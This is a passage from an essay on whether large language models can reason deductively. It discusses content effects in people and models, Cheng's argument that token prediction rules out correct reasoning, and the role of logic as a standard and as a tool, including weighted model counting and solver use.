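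They held that a language model can think only fast and "cannot stop and think", because it uses about the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the next word is to find. The dialogue appeared in June 2024, before OpenAI and others released models trained to reason at length. The point about tokens is still roughly true, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. A model that must give the product of 23 and 78 at once can do very little computation before answering. A model that first writes "20 × 78 = 1,560" and "3 × 78 = 234" can read those results back and add them to get 1,794. It uses more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens, much as people use pencil and paper.

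This suggests that slow thinking can be made out of many fast steps, which fits the claim that deduction is a skill. Researchers disagree about whether training on problems with checkable answers teaches a model new ways to reason or mainly makes it use the ones it already had more often. According to the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in *On the relevance of logic for AI* (Belle, 2025), people also need long training to reason logically, because they do it with brain systems that are not optimized for logic.

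In August 2024 Gurevich still described language models as "notoriously weak in deduction" and wrote that figuring out how machines could learn it would be a momentous advance. Two years later that advance seems largely to have happened. This counts against his description of the models but supports his view of the founders, since the machines learned deduction without having it as their foundation.

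### Rules or familiar subjects

A reasoner who only followed formal rules would do equally well on any subject. People don't. Many accept this argument:

- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore roses are flowers.

The argument about roses is invalid, which becomes obvious if we replace "roses" with "dogs". People tend to accept inferences whose conclusions they already believe and reject those whose conclusions they don't, whether or not the inferences are valid. Psychologists call this the content effect.

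In the best-known demonstration that subject matter affects reasoning, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people correctly choose to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although the problem has the same form.

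Seals and Shalin (2024), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, tested several language models on deductive reasoning problems. The models had limited success, and changing a problem's content or presentation affected them differently than it affects people, so they weren't simply copying human mistakes from their training text.

An earlier study, *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), tested a model on arguments whose premises were true, false or about made-up categories. The model did much better with true premises, and its accuracy on those didn't fall as the arguments grew from three steps to five. It did about equally well with the other two kinds. With true premises, it was probably using facts from its training to reach the conclusion. Some of its correct proofs also contained invalid steps from which it later recovered.

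Newer models do better, but the effect persists. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) presents roughly 2,000 problems about what is obligatory, permitted, certain or possible. Some agreed with common sense, some contradicted it, and some used nonsense words. The models mostly followed valid patterns, but the content of the problems still affected their answers. Even the best models often handled an inference and its contrapositive differently. For instance, a model might accept that what is obligatory is permitted but fail to infer that what is not permitted is not obligatory.

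Some of that inconsistency may come from the wording. One inference presented as valid goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health." But "can choose" suggests that you could also choose not to, so a model that rejects the inference may be understanding the English correctly.

In a cleaner test, researchers took a set of Lean exercises about the natural numbers and gave the definitions and theorems meaningless names. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less accurate. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had training in extended reasoning, stayed as accurate as before, though all the models took longer. But Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found in *Syntactic Blind Spots* that models often fail on mathematical problems whose grammar differs from that of their training problems, because they apply a familiar method where it doesn't fit.

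*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, that the architecture of language models prevents reliable deduction. Its best evidence is an experiment on family trees, in which language models did far worse than a network 100,000 times smaller that was designed for logical reasoning. In one language model's reasoning, the same person was both the father and the mother of another. The experiment is good evidence that built-in logical structure helps a small network, but much weaker evidence that language models have a permanent limit, because it tested models from 2024 or earlier and later ones have improved considerably.

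Content effects in models and people are evidence that neither reasons by formal rules alone. But they don't show that either is incapable of deduction, since mathematicians are presumably prone to them too and still prove theorems.

### Cheng's impossibility argument

Cheng (2025), in *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?*, holds that no improvement in scores could matter, because the way language models work rules out correct reasoning. Most of the definitions he needs are in an earlier paper, *Automated Generation of Massive Reasonable Empirical Theorems by Forward Reasoning* (2024), and a blog post, *Beyond Formalism*, outlines the later one. The argument goes roughly as follows:

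1. In correct reasoning, the premises give conclusive and relevant evidence for the conclusion.
2. To decide whether they do, one needs a criterion of validity, which a system of logic provides.
3. A language model picks tokens by their probability and contains no such criterion.
4. It therefore cannot evaluate whether its conclusions follow, or guarantee that they do.
5. So it can never reason correctly.

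The word "relevant" excludes classical logic, in which the contradiction "the moon is hollow and the moon is not hollow" implies that whales are mammals. Cheng prefers what he calls strong relevant logics, which require the premises and the conclusion to be connected in meaning.

If "correct" describes arguments, the success of learned systems doesn't show that intelligence needs no logical foundation. In his 2024 paper, Cheng writes that whether an argument is correct depends on how strongly its premises support its conclusion. An argument's origin doesn't change that support, so the argument that whales breathe air is equally valid whether it was produced by a logician, a language model, or random typing.

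Cheng could reply that he is talking about reasoning, which he defines as a process. This is a fair distinction, because a student who guesses the right answer hasn't reasoned correctly. But then he has to say what the process must include, and it's hard to find a requirement that people meet and language models can't:

- Perhaps some logic must be able to justify the arguments. A model meets this requirement whenever a proof checker accepts its proof.
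- Perhaps the reasoner must consult a system of logic. Maria doesn't do that when she infers that the library is open, and nobody could have done it before there were systems of logic.
- Perhaps the process must be guaranteed never to go wrong. No human being qualifies.

A better requirement is that the reasoner draws the conclusion because it follows from the premises, and wouldn't have drawn it otherwise. That excludes the student and the monkey. Researchers can test whether a model meets this requirement by changing the premises and checking whether the conclusion changes when it should. The tests with false premises and meaningless names do this, and the results differ from model to model.

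The third step also has a problem, because "picks tokens by their probability" describes how a model delivers its output but not how it computes the probabilities. Belle cites a proof that attention, the mechanism by which current models relate tokens to one another, can in principle carry out any computation. Under the idealized assumptions of such proofs, a network could run a theorem prover internally and assign all the probability to the next token of a valid proof. It would still be predicting tokens, but it would never take an invalid step. Actual models may not work this way, but a general description of token prediction doesn't rule it out, so it can't establish that they can *never* reason correctly.

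Cheng is still right that token prediction alone gives no guarantee. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly argues that a model can offer a plausible explanation without knowing whether it is right. It grants that people do this too, but adds that they have safeguards such as experiments, debate and logical scrutiny. Most of those safeguards lie outside any one person's head, and a model that sends its proofs to a checker has one of them. How someone reached a conclusion affects how far we should trust an unchecked argument, but not whether the argument is valid.

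*Beyond Formalism* answers Cheng differently, arguing that reasoning is exploratory and that discovery requires looseness. That may be true of how people and models come up with ideas, but it doesn't help answer Cheng's question of whether the conclusions follow.

### Logic as the standard

Astra's score measures how often it gives the right answers, and an answer to a mathematical problem is right if it follows from the definitions and axioms. The score therefore doesn't undermine logic as a standard. If anything, a model that reasons better agrees with logic more often. Belle points out more generally that nobody can test for a capability such as deduction without first defining it.

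Human mistakes don't refute the standard either. The card problem is strong evidence that logic doesn't describe how people think, but most people who get it wrong accept logic as the standard. Once someone explains the problem, they agree that they should have turned over the 7.

The standard is less clear outside mathematics. In the usual logic of obligation, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", which sounds wrong to most people. "You may eat an apple or a banana" does not imply "You may eat an apple", though most people would think it does. In these cases the logic seems more at fault than the people, so Ozeki and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a model will follow the logic or ordinary judgment. A model that rejected the inference about burning the letter would be marked wrong under the usual logic, even though most people would agree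 with it.

Gurevich wants logic to expand into a science of all kinds of reasoning, including fast thinking. He expects deduction to play an important role in AI if that happens. Logicians might then judge a snap decision by whether it was sensible given the information available, which validity alone can't determine.

### Logic as a tool

Belle's paper defends symbolic logic against people who think AI has outgrown it. He believes many of them have in mind only textbook classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. In some other logics, "Ben is tall" can be true to a degree, and SMT solvers can reason about real numbers. Default logics allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and methods such as the semantic loss make a rule part of a network's training.

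His most important reply concerns uncertainty, which critics often say logic can't handle. Suppose the ground is wet exactly when it has rained or the sprinkler has been on. Rain has a probability of 0.3 and the sprinkler 0.5, and they are independent. Each row of the truth table then gets a weight:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Weight | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.15 | wet |
| yes | no | 0.15 | wet |
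| no | yes | 0.35 | wet |
| no | no | 0.35 | dry |

The probability of wet ground is the total weight of the rows where it is wet, 0.65. The probability that it has rained, given that the ground is wet, is 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46. This method, weighted model counting, can calculate the same probabilities as other standard methods. Logic can also express uncertainty without any numbers. "Ada is in the canteen or the car park" is useful even if nobody can say how likely each place is. McCarthy and Hayes made this point in 1969, objecting that people seldom have the information to assign a probability to everything.

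These replies show that logic is more flexible than its critics suppose, but they don't show that intelligence needs it. Belle compares logic to aerodynamics, which lets engineers build airplanes without copying feathers, and he doesn't claim that people have symbols in their heads. He accepts that some future architecture might make logical tools redundant, though he thinks people would still need logic to analyse it.

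Belle's case for combining networks with logic rests partly on the unreliability of language models, but his evidence for that runs only to about 2024 and is out of date. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) repeats the case, arguing against the view that scaling up models is enough. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination of learning and formal reasoning crucial for science and engineering. Astra's results make it hard to argue that a learned system needs a separate logical component to solve difficult problems, though it may still need one to guarantee its answers. Belle also counts a chatbot that calls a mathematics program as neurosymbolic, which risks settling the argument by definition, since nearly every successful assistant would then support his view.

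The computer scientist Henry Kautz accepts the label "tools" for such programs. His paper "Tools Are All You Need", in the same volume as Gurevich's, argues that a language model with access to reasoning tools is enough for true artificial intelligence. Kautz concedes that language models make mistakes people wouldn't, sometimes solving hard problems and then failing simple ones, but he says this shows only that their intelligence isn't human.

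Kautz used a puzzle that GPT-4 got wrong in 2024 to show why a model should pass such problems to a solver. Alice, Bob and Charles each own one of three houses in a row, and each house has a bird, a cat or a dog. Alice has the cat, the dog's house is not next to the cat's, and Charles's house is to the right of Alice's. The cat and the dog must be at opposite ends, with the bird in the middle. Alice can't be at the right-hand end, because Charles is to the right of her, so she and the cat are at the left-hand end.

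As worded, though, the clues don't determine where Charles lives. He could live in the middle house with the bird or in the right-hand house with the dog, unless "to the right of" means "immediately to the right of". A solver that receives the clues as formulas will return one of these arrangements and stop. To find the other, the user has to add a formula that rules out the first and run the solver again. The solver will do both searches correctly, but the person or model using it has to recognize the need for the second.
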